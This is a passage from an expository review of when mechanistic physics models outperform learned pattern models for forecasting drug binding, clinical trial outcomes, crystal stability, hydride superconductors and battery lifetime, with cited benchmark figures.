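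Molecular weight is a useful baseline because larger molecules have more atoms that can touch the protein. For 643 compounds tested on one little-studied protein, weight alone had a rank correlation of 0.47 with affinity, compared with 0.49 for Nesso-1's predictions and 0.40 for Boltz-2's. This is only one protein, but the situation is similar at the start of a new drug project.

Physics should have its greatest advantage on unfamiliar proteins, because the forces between atoms are the same in a new family as in an old one. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested smina, a docking program, but not a free-energy method. Smina was no more accurate on familiar proteins than on unfamiliar ones, but it was poor on both, with a correlation of about 0.1. The advantage is therefore plausible, but there is still no direct comparison of free-energy methods with learned models on unfamiliar proteins.

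Newer models have narrowed the gap for poses. *TerraBind* (2026) describes Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,687 structures published after September 2021, the training cutoff of several leading models. On the structures least like earlier ones, AlphaFold 3 got 23% right and IsoDDE got 50%. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that OpenDDE, an open model, has reached IsoDDE's published accuracy on several structure benchmarks, so this accuracy may not require secret data.

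The evidence on affinity is less settled. IsoDDE's accuracy reportedly stayed about the same for molecules with low, medium and high similarity to known ones. But Nesso-1 and Boltz-2 were weak on unfamiliar protein families, which is a different kind of novelty from unfamiliar molecules.

A small amount of new data can also help a learned model. STORM had a correlation near zero on ALPK1, a protein absent from its training data. After further training on 80 measured compounds, it predicted the rest substantially better.

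### Binding sites that should no longer work

Masters and colleagues destroyed binding sites to test whether co-folding models respond to the sites' physics. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place.

The researchers first replaced every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest one, which removed those charges. All four models tested, including AlphaFold 3, still placed ATP the same way. Next, the researchers filled the site with phenylalanine, which has a bulky ring that should push ATP out. Some models shifted the molecule, but all still favoured the old site, and several structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

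CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they may have memorized it. But three of the four behaved the same way with a structure of MEK1 bound to a drug, which was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the poses it had predicted correctly before the changes stayed in place. The model's confidence score didn't reliably flag the problem.

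This is good evidence that the models often place a molecule by recognising the protein as a whole. It is weaker evidence about how they perform in drug research, because a co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere even if it doesn't bind, and because chemists rarely need predictions for a protein whose entire binding site has changed.

Genetic variants are a more realistic test. *BoltzOmics* compared Boltz-2 with docking programs on mutated forms of four proteins. Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.60 with measured affinity, while the docking programs' predictions had about 0.36 to 0.40. Boltz-2 lost more accuracy than the docking programs did, falling from about 0.75 on the unmutated proteins, but it still predicted affinity better.

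The models also respond to some changes in the drug. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar molecule to prevent its usual hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the site. Another model, Chai-1, moved it after the first addition.

The antiviral review reports that Boltz-2's affinity predictions hardly changed when researchers altered the pose or mutated the binding site, which is hard to reconcile with a model that calculates affinity from contacts between atoms. The review also describes one argument that Boltz-2 has learned some physics, which is that its prediction did not repeat an incorrect measurement in its training data. A regression could also avoid that error by averaging over similar molecules with correct measurements.

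Boltz-2x, an optional version of Boltz-2, adds physics-based penalties while it builds the structure, which greatly reduces the most obvious physical errors, such as overlapping atoms and wrongly arranged bonds. This makes it a hybrid model, although the penalties apply to the structure and not to the affinity estimate.

### Where the simulations fail

A free-energy calculation depends on its starting structure. If molecule A starts in the wrong pose, a few nanoseconds of simulation may not be enough for it to move into the right one.

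Large movements of the protein cause similar problems. Some binding sites open only when a drug arrives, and the change can take thousands of times longer than the simulation. When it does, the calculation gives a precise answer for the wrong protein shape. Wan and colleagues add that slightly different starting conditions can produce quite different results, so they use 10 to 25 runs per compound. FEP also does poorly on some important protein families, such as the receptors called GPCRs, unless experts prepare each system individually.

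Learned models share some of these weaknesses. Passaro and colleagues say that Boltz-2 often misses large changes in shape and that its affinity network doesn't explicitly represent water or ions, which help some drugs bind. If Boltz-2 predicts the wrong binding site, its affinity estimate is also unreliable.

Many of the failures of physics simulations come from the starting structure, and learned models are best at predicting structures. A hybrid procedure, Boltz-ABFE, therefore uses Boltz-2 to predict the structure and a simulation to calculate the affinity. Learned weather models often do the reverse, starting from a state produced by a physics model. On a kinase called TYK2, the hybrid's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with experiment, compared with 0.83 for Boltz-2 alone. The hybrid's average error was 0.42 kcal/mol after subtracting a constant offset of 0.92 kcal/mol. TYK2 is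 a favourable case, so errors will probably be larger for other proteins.

The same team used Boltz-2 to search about 525,000 purchasable compounds for ones that bind TYK2, then ran the slower calculation on the best 10 from each of two collections. That calculation predicted that 18 of the 20 would bind and none of 10 randomly chosen compounds would. No laboratory had tested these compounds when the results appeared, so the search shows only that the two methods agreed.

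## Does knowing a disease mechanism predict which drugs will work in patients?

A drug that binds its target tightly can still fail. It has to reach the right tissue at a safe dose, the target has to matter in the disease, and acting on it has to help patients more than it harms them. Roughly 10% of programmes entering clinical trials end in approval, according to Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. A drug would succeed about that often if it needed five independent things to go right, each with a 63% chance.

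Phase 1 trials mainly check a drug's safety in a small group. Phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and phase 3 trials test that in many more patients. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about half of all failures come from lack of efficacy and about a quarter from safety problems. Drugs often lack efficacy because the theory of the disease was wrong or incomplete, though a poor choice of dose or patients can also be the cause.

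### Starting from a target or from an effect

In target-based discovery, researchers choose a molecule, usually a protein, that they think helps cause the disease, then look for a drug that changes what that molecule does. In phenotypic discovery, they give many compounds to diseased cells or animals and keep the ones that help. They may learn only later which protein those compounds act on. Phenotypic discovery doesn't require a theory of the disease, but the cells or animals have to respond as patients would.

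In 2011 Swinney and Anthony compared target-based drug discovery, which starts from a molecule thought to play a role in the disease, with phenotypic discovery, which tests compounds for their effects on cells or animals. Of the 259 drugs that US regulators approved from 1999 to 2008, 75 were first in class, meaning that they worked through a new molecular mechanism. Fifty of these were small molecules, of which 28 came from phenotypic discovery and 17 from target-based discovery. Among drugs that reused a known mechanism, 83 came from target-based discovery and 30 from phenotypic discovery. That makes sense if targets are most useful once an earlier drug has shown that they matter.

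Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, found the opposite. They traced all 113 first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013 and classed 78 as target-based. Target-based methods were fairly new, and the longer study period gave them more time to produce approved drugs.

The result also depends on how drugs are classified. The 28-to-17 count leaves out 25 biologics, such as antibodies, which researchers usually design for a known target. Counting all 25 as target-based would put target-based drugs ahead, 42 to 28. The two teams also disagreed about what counts as phenotypic. In an earlier version of their abstract, Eder and colleagues found that 31 of 106 drugs began without a target, but they attributed only 7 of the 31 to true phenotypic screening. Chemists developed many of the others from compounds whose effects they already knew.

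Neither count gives a success rate, because neither includes the failures. If companies had run five target-based programmes for every programme of another kind, the target-based ones would have succeeded less than half as often as the rest, even though they produced 78 of the 113 successes.

### Drugs whose targets have genetic support

Genetics allows a comparison of drug success rates. Someone who inherits a less active version of a gene has, in effect, taken a mild drug since birth against the protein that gene encodes. If such people get a disease less often, the protein probably contributes to it. The disease can't have caused the inherited variant, but it could have caused an abnormal protein level in a patient's blood.

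Minikel and colleagues took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of programmes added since 2000. They compared these with 81,939 published links between genes and traits. A pair had genetic support if its target gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3% of them. They then calculated:

relative success = (share of supported programmes that succeed) / (share of unsupported programmes that succeed)

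Supported programmes were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from phase 1 to launch. If 9% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 23% of supported ones would, so most would still fail.

The ratio was above 2 in 11 of 17 disease areas, and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. *ct-validation* (Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues, 2026) lists the original ratios for each step as 1.08 from phase 1 to phase 2, 1.57 from phase 2 to phase 3, and 1.28 from phase 3 to approval. Genetic support therefore helped most at the stage where trials first test efficacy, as we would expect if such support shows that a target matters in the disease.

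The ratio also depended on how sure researchers were of the causal gene. It was 3.7 for evidence from Mendelian disorders, in which a mutation in a single gene causes the disease. For common diseases, the evidence comes from genome-wide association studies, which look for variants that are more frequent in patients than in other people. About 90% of these variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so researchers have to infer which gene each one affects. In Minikel's data, the ratio was higher when they could infer the gene with more confidence. The size of the variant's effect on the disease did not significantly change the ratio.

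*Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing the causal gene, using 992 target–disease pairs. Choosing the gene nearest the variant gave an odds ratio of 3.76 for approval. A machine-learned score that combines distance with other evidence gave 3.40, although its developers had trained it partly on genes known from pharmacology. Choosing the gene by evidence that the same variant changes its activity gave 0.90, which is indistinguishable from no effect. When this evidence pointed to a gene other than the nearest one, only 1 of 34 targets led to an approved drug.

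This result is surprising if more mechanistic detail should improve a forecast, because a change in gene activity is much closer to a mechanism than distance along a chromosome is. Ji and colleagues suggest that natural selection has removed most variants that strongly affect the activity of important genes, so studies of gene activity mostly detect less important genes. The nearest-gene rule may also have done well partly because companies used to favor nearby genes as targets, though the analysis included an adjustment meant to account for how popular each target had been.

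All these ratios were calculated in hindsight. Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that the benefit of choosing targets this way in advance remains unclear. Czech, Wojdyla and colleagues came closer to a real forecast in *Clinical Advancement Forecasting* by recording when each piece of evidence appeared. The 2% of target–disease pairs that their statistical model ranked highest were up to four or five times as likely to advance beyond phase 2.

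The estimate also depends on the trial data. Kostiuk and colleagues reproduced the original result with a ratio of 2.63, but got only 1.52 when they used open genetic data and pooled trial data from several open sources. Part of the drop occurred because the pooled data cover a broader set of diseases, which raised the base success rate from 14% to 36% and left less room for a large ratio. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to the base rate, fell only from 2.53 to 2.25. A single curated open source gave 2.92, so the advantage doesn't depend on the commercial database.

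Genetic support is much more useful for ranking existing drug programmes than for finding new drugs. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues listed 19 genes with Mendelian evidence, and 4 of them (21%) are targets of approved drugs. Of 645 genes added by recent genome-wide studies, 2 (0.3%) are targets of approved drugs. Many of the others may be hard to reach with a drug, or may have been linked to diabetes too recently for anyone to have tried.

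### Two plausible mechanisms that raised deaths

Many drug programmes aim to change a marker, such as cholesterol, that seems to lead to the disease. A drug's effect on deaths is then roughly:

effect on deaths = (effect on the marker × the marker's effect on deaths) + effects by other routes

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 given placebo.

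The researchers had checked the drugs' effect on the marker before the comparison began, so a failure to suppress extra beats can't explain the result. The extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, so suppressing them did little good. The drugs also slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off fatal rhythms in damaged muscle, and the theory left out this effect. A purely statistical forecast would have done no better, because the data before the trial linked extra beats to deaths.

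Torcetrapib failed for similar reasons. People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL), or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Pfizer tested it in 15,067 high-risk patients, all taking a statin. HDL rose by 72% and "bad" LDL cholesterol fell by 25%, as intended. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 in the other group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006.

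Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone. Later drugs that block CETP largely lacked these effects, which suggests that they came from the torcetrapib molecule and not from blocking CETP. If so, researchers could not have predicted them from knowledge of CETP alone.

Trials of the later drugs also tested whether raising HDL helps. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib raised it without preventing heart attacks. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9%, about as much as expected from its effect on other cholesterol. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that people with an inherited variant that raises HDL had no fewer heart attacks than others. This evidence would have been a useful warning, but it came six years after the trial ended.

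Genetic evidence can sometimes predict side effects that a drug causes by acting on its target. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) found that a side effect was 2.0 times as likely when genetic evidence linked the drug's target to a similar trait.

### Forecasting trial results from past trials

A statistical model can instead learn which kinds of trial tend to succeed. Such models are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.66 for phase 1, 0.60 for phase 2 and 0.66 for phase 3, all without using a large language model. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*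 reports 0.84 for fine-tuned language models on a blinded set of studies but doesn't break the result down by phase.

High scores on past trials can be misleading. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. On 675 past trials, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an AUC of 0.92. But the registry replaces planned enrolment with the number of patients who actually joined, which reveals many of the trials that stopped early. The models also recognised many of the trials, giving the exact eight-digit registry number for 43–69% of them from a description that omitted the title and number.

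Fezzi then removed enrolment and tested 136 trials whose status became final after 1 December 2025. Opus 5.5 scored 0.72 and GPT-5.5, whose training data ended on that date, scored 0.65. These scores show real but modest skill. They provide little evidence about disease mechanisms, because lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in the main data.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question. It excludes any trial for which a web search found a public result before a cutoff date, then asks about results that appeared later. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, for the 31 August 2025 cutoff. Guessing would score 50%.

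| Method | Did the drug significantly beat the comparator? | Did the trial meet its endpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62% | 66% |
| Small neural network | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with similar past trials | 74% | 63% |

The language models did better than the simpler models on one of the two questions and worse on the other. They date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found that adding animal and observational studies made the language models' forecasts worse. Results from similar completed trials were more useful but didn't help consistently.

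A forecaster can do well on such questions without knowing anything about the drug, for example by learning that placebo groups improve a lot in some diseases. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested for this by giving each model the same trials with and without information about the treatment. Skill here is the percentage by which that information reduced the squared error.

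The test used 878 differences between treatment and comparison groups, from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later. A model built from decision trees and trained on earlier trials had a skill of −12%, so treatment information made it slightly worse. Claude Sonnet 5 had a skill of 20% (95% interval 8% to 31%). Its forecasts also changed sensibly with the treatment. Swapping the two groups reversed the predicted direction in 86% of cases, and substituting an unrelated drug made the forecasts less accurate than hiding the drug did.

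The 20% probably understates the model's knowledge of treatments, because the rest of a trial's description often implies the type of drug. With the treatment hidden, a smaller model still identified the drug's class 45% of the time. But some of the results may have been in Sonnet 5's training data. Koyun could check for this only with an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B. On 217 comparisons from after Llama's training cutoff, its skill was 1%, with an interval from −10% to 12%, which is too wide to show whether having the results in training data makes a difference.

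Side effects may be easier to forecast. In *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted which of a trial's two groups would have the higher proportion of serious adverse events, with an AUC of 0.78.

### Simulating the drug and the disease

Drug developers also build mechanistic simulations, often called quantitative systems pharmacology models. These use equations to follow a drug through the body and calculate its effect on the disease process. A simple equation for a drug that blocks the production of some marker M is:

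dM/dt = k_in × (1 − share of target occupied) − k_out × M

The body makes the marker at rate k_in and clears it at rate k_out. If the drug occupies 83% of its target, as in the earlier binding example, the marker settles at 17% of its untreated level. Developers can measure most of these quantities, so such models help them choose a dose.

To predict whether patients will live longer, modellers need another equation linking the marker to the disease, and they have to estimate that link from patient data or assume it. A simulation of torcetrapib could have correctly predicted the rise in HDL but wrongly forecast fewer deaths.

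Koyun points out that the "digital twins" of patients that industry uses in trials predict how patients would fare in the comparison group, without the new drug. They make a trial's estimate of the drug's effect more precise, but they don't forecast that effect. Koyun also screened 447 clinical papers from workshops at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Of the 26 that modelled a patient's clinical course or a trial group, none had an abstract describing a model that both represented the treatment and had been checked against a real trial group.

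A fair comparison would collect forecasts of the treatment effect before each trial's results are known, and include a baseline forecast that uses the trial's design but no information about the drug. Some developers already record forecasts in advance. Formation Bio's *Introducing Delphi* describes storing time-stamped forecasts that combine evidence on the drug's mechanism, genetics and earlier trials. It reports a correct forecast for a phase 2 trial of abdakibart in a chronic skin disease, but gives no overall accuracy.

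## When does physics predict new materials and their failure better than patterns in known ones?

A crystal's behavior is easier to calculate than a patient's because a crystal repeats one small arrangement of atoms. The same equations also govern its electrons whether or not anyone has made it, so physics should predict new crystals well. Predicting how long a battery or a steel pipe will last is harder, because several kinds of damage build up over years.

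### Density functional theory

Electrons hold a crystal together, and they obey the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics. Its exact solution depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. An iron atom has 26 electrons, so a table of the solution would need 78 coordinates, three for each electron. With only ten points per coordinate, the table would contain 10⁷⁸ numbers.

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by working with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space, which needs only three coordinates. A theorem from 1964 guarantees that this density determines the lowest possible energy:

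energy = motion of electrons + attraction to nuclei + repulsion between electrons + exchange–correlation energy

The last term covers the remaining quantum effects. Nobody knows its exact formula, so physicists use approximations. The large materials databases mostly use one called PBE, while SCAN and its variant r²SCAN are newer and need more computing.

The user supplies the elements, their positions in the repeating cell and a choice of approximation. The program starts from a guess at the electron density, calculates how electrons would behave in it, uses the result to calculate a new density, and repeats this until the density stops changing. It then calculates the crystal's energy and the force on each atom. A second loop moves the atoms along those forces until the forces are close to zero. In standard programs, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so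 a cell with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long.

The calculation uses no measurements of the new compound, but some curve fitting remains. The Materials Project, a large public database, adds empirical corrections for oxides and some other compounds (Aduru 2026, *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*).

### The test of stability

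A compound can release energy when it forms from its elements and still be unstable, because a mixture of other compounds may have even lower energy. The test is therefore:

energy relative to competitors = energy of the compound − energy of the best competing mixture

Suppose the compound AB has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to its pure elements. A proposed compound A₃B could separate into AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, and the mixture would have an energy of −0.20 eV per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −0.25, it is 0.05 below the mixture and should be stable. If it is −0.15, A₃B should break up. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable materials are the corners of a lower boundary called the convex hull.

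Aduru cites a comparison with experiment on 646 reactions of this kind, in which PBE had an average error of 0.070 eV per atom and SCAN 0.059. Both errors exceed the 0.05 margin in the example. The hull can also omit a competitor because nobody has calculated it. It also applies at absolute zero, while chemists make most crystals in hot furnaces.

### Superconductors under pressure

Calculation has had its clearest success with superconductors, which carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. For most of the 20th century, experimenters found them through trial and error and intuition. The best-known guide was a set of rules that the physicist Bernd Matthias based on the record holders of his time, such as Nb₃Sn. *Materials Design for New Superconductors* (2016) repeats a version from a lecture, in which researchers should look for high symmetry and peaks in the density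 of states (many electrons at nearly the same energy), and avoid oxygen, magnetism, insulators and theorists. The article adds that this list is not completely fair to Matthias.

In Physics Today in 1971, Matthias wrote that raising the critical temperature by a factor of 1.5 was a distinct possibility, but he called room-temperature superconductivity "pure science fiction". The rule against oxygen failed in the 1980s, when experimenters discovered copper oxides with much higher critical temperatures. Theory had not predicted these materials either.

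Calculation did better with conventional superconductors, in which vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. Light atoms vibrate fastest, which favours a high critical temperature, and hydrogen is the lightest. Tran, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics*, trace the search to 2004, when Neil Ashcroft predicted that hydrogen-rich compounds might superconduct at high temperatures, probably under pressure. Researchers then used DFT to find which compounds would be stable at a given pressure and how strongly their vibrations would act on electrons. They usually estimated the critical temperature with this formula:

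T_c = (ω/1.2) × exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))]

Here ω is an average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the coupling between vibrations and electrons, and μ represents the repulsion between electrons. In 2014 a calculation for the sulphur hydride H₃S at 200 gigapascals (GPa), about two million times atmospheric pressure, gave ω = 1,335 kelvin (K) and λ = 2.19. With μ between 0.10 and 0.13, the formula gives 191 to 204 K. A year later, experimenters measured 203 K at 155 GPa.

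The highest critical temperature of any earlier conventional superconductor was 39 K, and the calculation correctly predicted one five times as high. A fitted model would have had little relevant data, because a widely used database of about 31,000 formulas lists critical temperatures at ordinary pressure. Matthias's rules partly fit the new compounds in hindsight, since many are highly symmetrical and have a high density of states, but the rules gave no reason to try compressing hydrogen compounds.

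The close agreement for H₃S was partly luck. Researchers choose μ empirically, usually between 0.10 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the prediction would have been 161 K. The formula is also reliable only for λ up to about 1.5. But even a prediction of 161 K would have led experimenters to the right compound.

The table compares calculations with later measurements. The comparison is approximate because the pressures often differ. The last row comes from *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Tran and colleagues.

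| Compound | Calculated critical temperature | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| SiH₄ | 45–55 K at 90 and 125 GPa | 17.5 K at 90 GPa |
| H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa | 203 K at 155 GPa |
| LaH₁₀ | 274–286 K at 210 GPa | 250 K at 170 GPa |
| YH₉ | 260 K at 150 GPa | 243 K at 201 GPa |
| CeH₁₀ | 50–60 K at 200 GPa | 115 K at 95 GPa |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ | 296 K at 250 GPa | 298 K at 260 GPa |

For silane (SiH₄), the calculation also gave the wrong crystal structure for the superconducting phase. Experimenters made LaH₁₀ in the predicted structure, but at a pressure where that structure should have been unstable according to the calculation. Tran and colleagues report that early calculations left out some effects of the atoms' vibrations.

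LaSc₂H₂₄ is the first superconductor to reach room temperature, but it needs a pressure that Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* compares to that at the centre of the Earth. Calculations predicted that it would be stable from 167 GPa, but about ten attempts to make it between 200 and 250 GPa failed. The same group predicted the material and made it. They measured zero resistance and showed that a magnetic field lowers the critical temperature, but they could not directly observe the material expelling a magnetic field because their samples were too small. Researchers have retracted several other claims about hydrides. Rini's *Superconductivity Experts Speak Up for Hydride Research* describes an independent analysis of some disputed data, which concluded that the superconductivity is probably genuine.

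These successes don't give a success rate, because theorists have published thousands of predictions and experimenters have tested only dozens. Tran and colleagues list 21 confirmed compounds, but five have no earlier calculation and another five have a calculation published with the measurement. The method also covers only conventional superconductors, about a third of those known. For the rest, including the copper oxides, physicists don't agree on the mechanism.

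### Crystals at ordinary pressure

A less selective test gave much worse results. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and identified the products with X-rays. Only eight formed the predicted structure or a close alternative. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, and three were new compounds by the team's strict standard.

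The most common problem was disorder: in ten cases the atoms formed a related crystal in which two or more elements seemed to share positions at random, although for three the X-rays could not rule out the predicted order. The databases' calculations cover only ordered crystals at absolute zero, but heat favours random mixing. Some of the calculated energies were also unreliable. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

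A model trained on known materials helped to identify the bad predictions by estimating the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone. None of the 14 targets with an estimated chance above 50% formed as predicted. Eleven targets had a low chance of disorder, lay below the hull in one of the databases and had no vibrations that would make the structure collapse. Eight of those 11 formed, compared with none of the other 23. The team chose this combination of criteria using the same 34 results, so it still needs to be tested on new compounds.

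Success also depends on which compounds researchers try. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. Its chemists worked within one family of compounds, where they had good intuition about what is stable. Their cleanest products lay at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, nearly twice PBE's typical error. Another group, working with sulphides and selenides, made none of its 15 candidates.

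### Networks that imitate the calculation

A machine-learned potential is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts the results of DFT at a much lower cost. Most add up a contribution from each atom:

energy = sum over atoms of network(elements and positions of nearby atoms)

"Nearby" often means within 6 ångströms, a few atoms away. The computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of atoms, not its cube. The force on an atom follows from how the energy changes when the atom moves. Training adjusts the network until its energies, forces and stresses match those from DFT.

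The finished network is a phenomenological model of a mechanistic model's output. It doesn't solve for electrons, but it learned from calculations that did, much as learned weather models train on data partly produced by a physics-based model.

Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) designed the main benchmark, Matbench Discovery, to test how well such networks select crystals for a full calculation. According to *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget* (2025), a network must settle the atoms in 257,487 proposed structures and predict their energies, which the benchmark uses to classify each structure as stable or unstable. It then checks these classifications against DFT results. The F1 score combines the share of "stable" predictions that are right with the share of stable crystals found, and a perfect score is 1.

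The table shows some standings from Matbench Discovery on 25 November 2026. The last column gives the error in predicting how vibrations carry heat, from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Network | Date added | Structures in training data | F1 | Energy error (eV per atom) | Vibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT (leader) | October 2026 | 6.6 million | 0.935 | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj | June 2026 | 146,000 | 0.857 | 0.029 | 0.211 |
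| eqV2 M | October 2024 | 3.4 million | 0.917 | 0.020 | 1.771 |
| GNoME's network | February 2024 | 6 million | 0.829 | 0.035 | none |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 146,000 | 0.669 | 0.057 | 0.682 |

When the leading model labels a crystal stable, it is right 93% of the time, while only about 15% of the candidates are stable. MACE-MP-0 and DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj were trained on the same 146,000 structures, so better network designs account for much of the progress since 2023. Networks trained on millions of structures do even better.

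The leading network's average energy error, 0.017 eV per atom, is about a quarter of PBE's error against experiment. Most of the remaining error in predicting real crystals therefore probably comes from DFT and the hull. A network with a perfect score would reproduce PBE's mistakes exactly and would still not account for disorder.

eqV2 M shows how a network can choose stable crystals well and fail at something else. Its F1 is close to the leader's, but its vibration error is near the maximum. Vibrations depend on how the energy changes when atoms move slightly, so a network needs the right shape of the energy surface around each resting position as well as the right energy there. eqV2 M predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy. All four networks on the list that do this have vibration errors above 1.6, as does only one of those that derive the forces. The networks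 differ in other ways too, but building in this physical rule appears to help.

Networks also make errors on atomic arrangements unlike their training data, which consist largely of atoms near their resting positions. Away from those positions, the networks tend to predict an energy surface that is too flat. If the predicted stiffness of a bond is 20% too low, for example, its predicted vibration frequency is about 11% too low. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) cites earlier work on this error, called systematic softening, and on its repair by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on new DFT calculations, so the correction also comes from the mechanistic model.

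### How many of GNoME's crystals are new?

In 2023 Google DeepMind used this division of labour on a large scale. Its system, GNoME, created candidates largely by swapping elements in known crystals, used a neural network to discard the unpromising ones and ran DFT on the rest. DeepMind used the DFT results, rather than the network's predictions, to decide which crystals were stable. It reported 381,000 new stable crystals, and later releases brought the public list to 554,054.

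A different approximation changes some of those judgements. Aduru analysed 139,541 of the crystals that DeepMind had recalculated with r²SCAN and found that 13% were no longer stable. The share ranged from 4% for one group of four-element metallic compounds to 31% for a group of four-element oxides. The disagreement doesn't show which calculation is right about any crystal. DeepMind chose which crystals to recalculate, so they may not be typical.

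How many of the crystals count as new depends on the definition. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) checked them against 55 sources. Only 3.3% matched a known crystal's structural fingerprint, but 55% failed at least one of four tests of novelty. The database contains 14.6 million structures, far more than laboratories have made, so many of the matches are probably to other calculated crystals.

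Compared with crystals that chemists have made, GNoME's have ordinary structures but unfamiliar combinations of elements. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 of them. About 77% had the same ratio of atoms as some crystal reported since 1980, but fewer than 4% had the same set of elements. DeepMind did not fully describe how it selected those 5,000, so they may be more unusual than the collection as a whole.

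Few of GNoME's predicted structures have been made so far. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 that laboratories had recently produced. It also used a learned model to pick crystals that chemists could probably make. Of the four-element crystals it picked, 81% contained at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals already made. Similar metals often swap places, so many of these might form disordered crystals instead. The metallic compounds that held up best under r²SCAN could be at particular risk of this, because neither calculation checks for disorder.

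A dispute about a robotic laboratory involved the same problem. In 2023 its developers reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. The Materials Project listed the targets as stable or nearly stable, and the developers had checked them against DeepMind's data. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that a second team re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. The second team found that about two-thirds were more likely known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and that chemists had already reported most of the others. The developers later revised their count to 36 of 57. They explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction system and that they had counted partly disordered versions as successes.

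Lying on the hull doesn't show whether a crystal would work well in a battery or as a magnet, and Aduru notes that critics have asked how many GNoME entries are new, credible and useful at once. As forecasts, the crystals are best treated as candidates whose success rate nobody has measured.

### Battery life from the first hundred cycles

Batteries lose capacity as people charge and discharge them. One cause is a film that grows on an electrode and uses up lithium. The film slows its own growth as it thickens, so a simple mechanistic model is:

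capacity lost = k × √(number of cycles)

Under this model, a battery that loses 2% in 100 cycles would take 10,000 cycles to lose 20%. But if metallic lithium starts to build up on the electrode, or the electrode material cracks, the battery fails much sooner. More detailed electrochemical models include these processes, but they need rates that are hard to measure inside a sealed cell.

Severson and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, predicted battery lifetimes statistically. They tested 124 commercial lithium iron phosphate cells under fast charging, with lifetimes from 150 to 2,300 cycles. Their regression relied mainly on the change in a cell's voltage curve between the 10th and 100th discharges, and predicted lifetimes with an average error of 9.1%. Another model used only the first five cycles to classify cells as short-lived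 or long-lived, and misclassified 4.9% of them.

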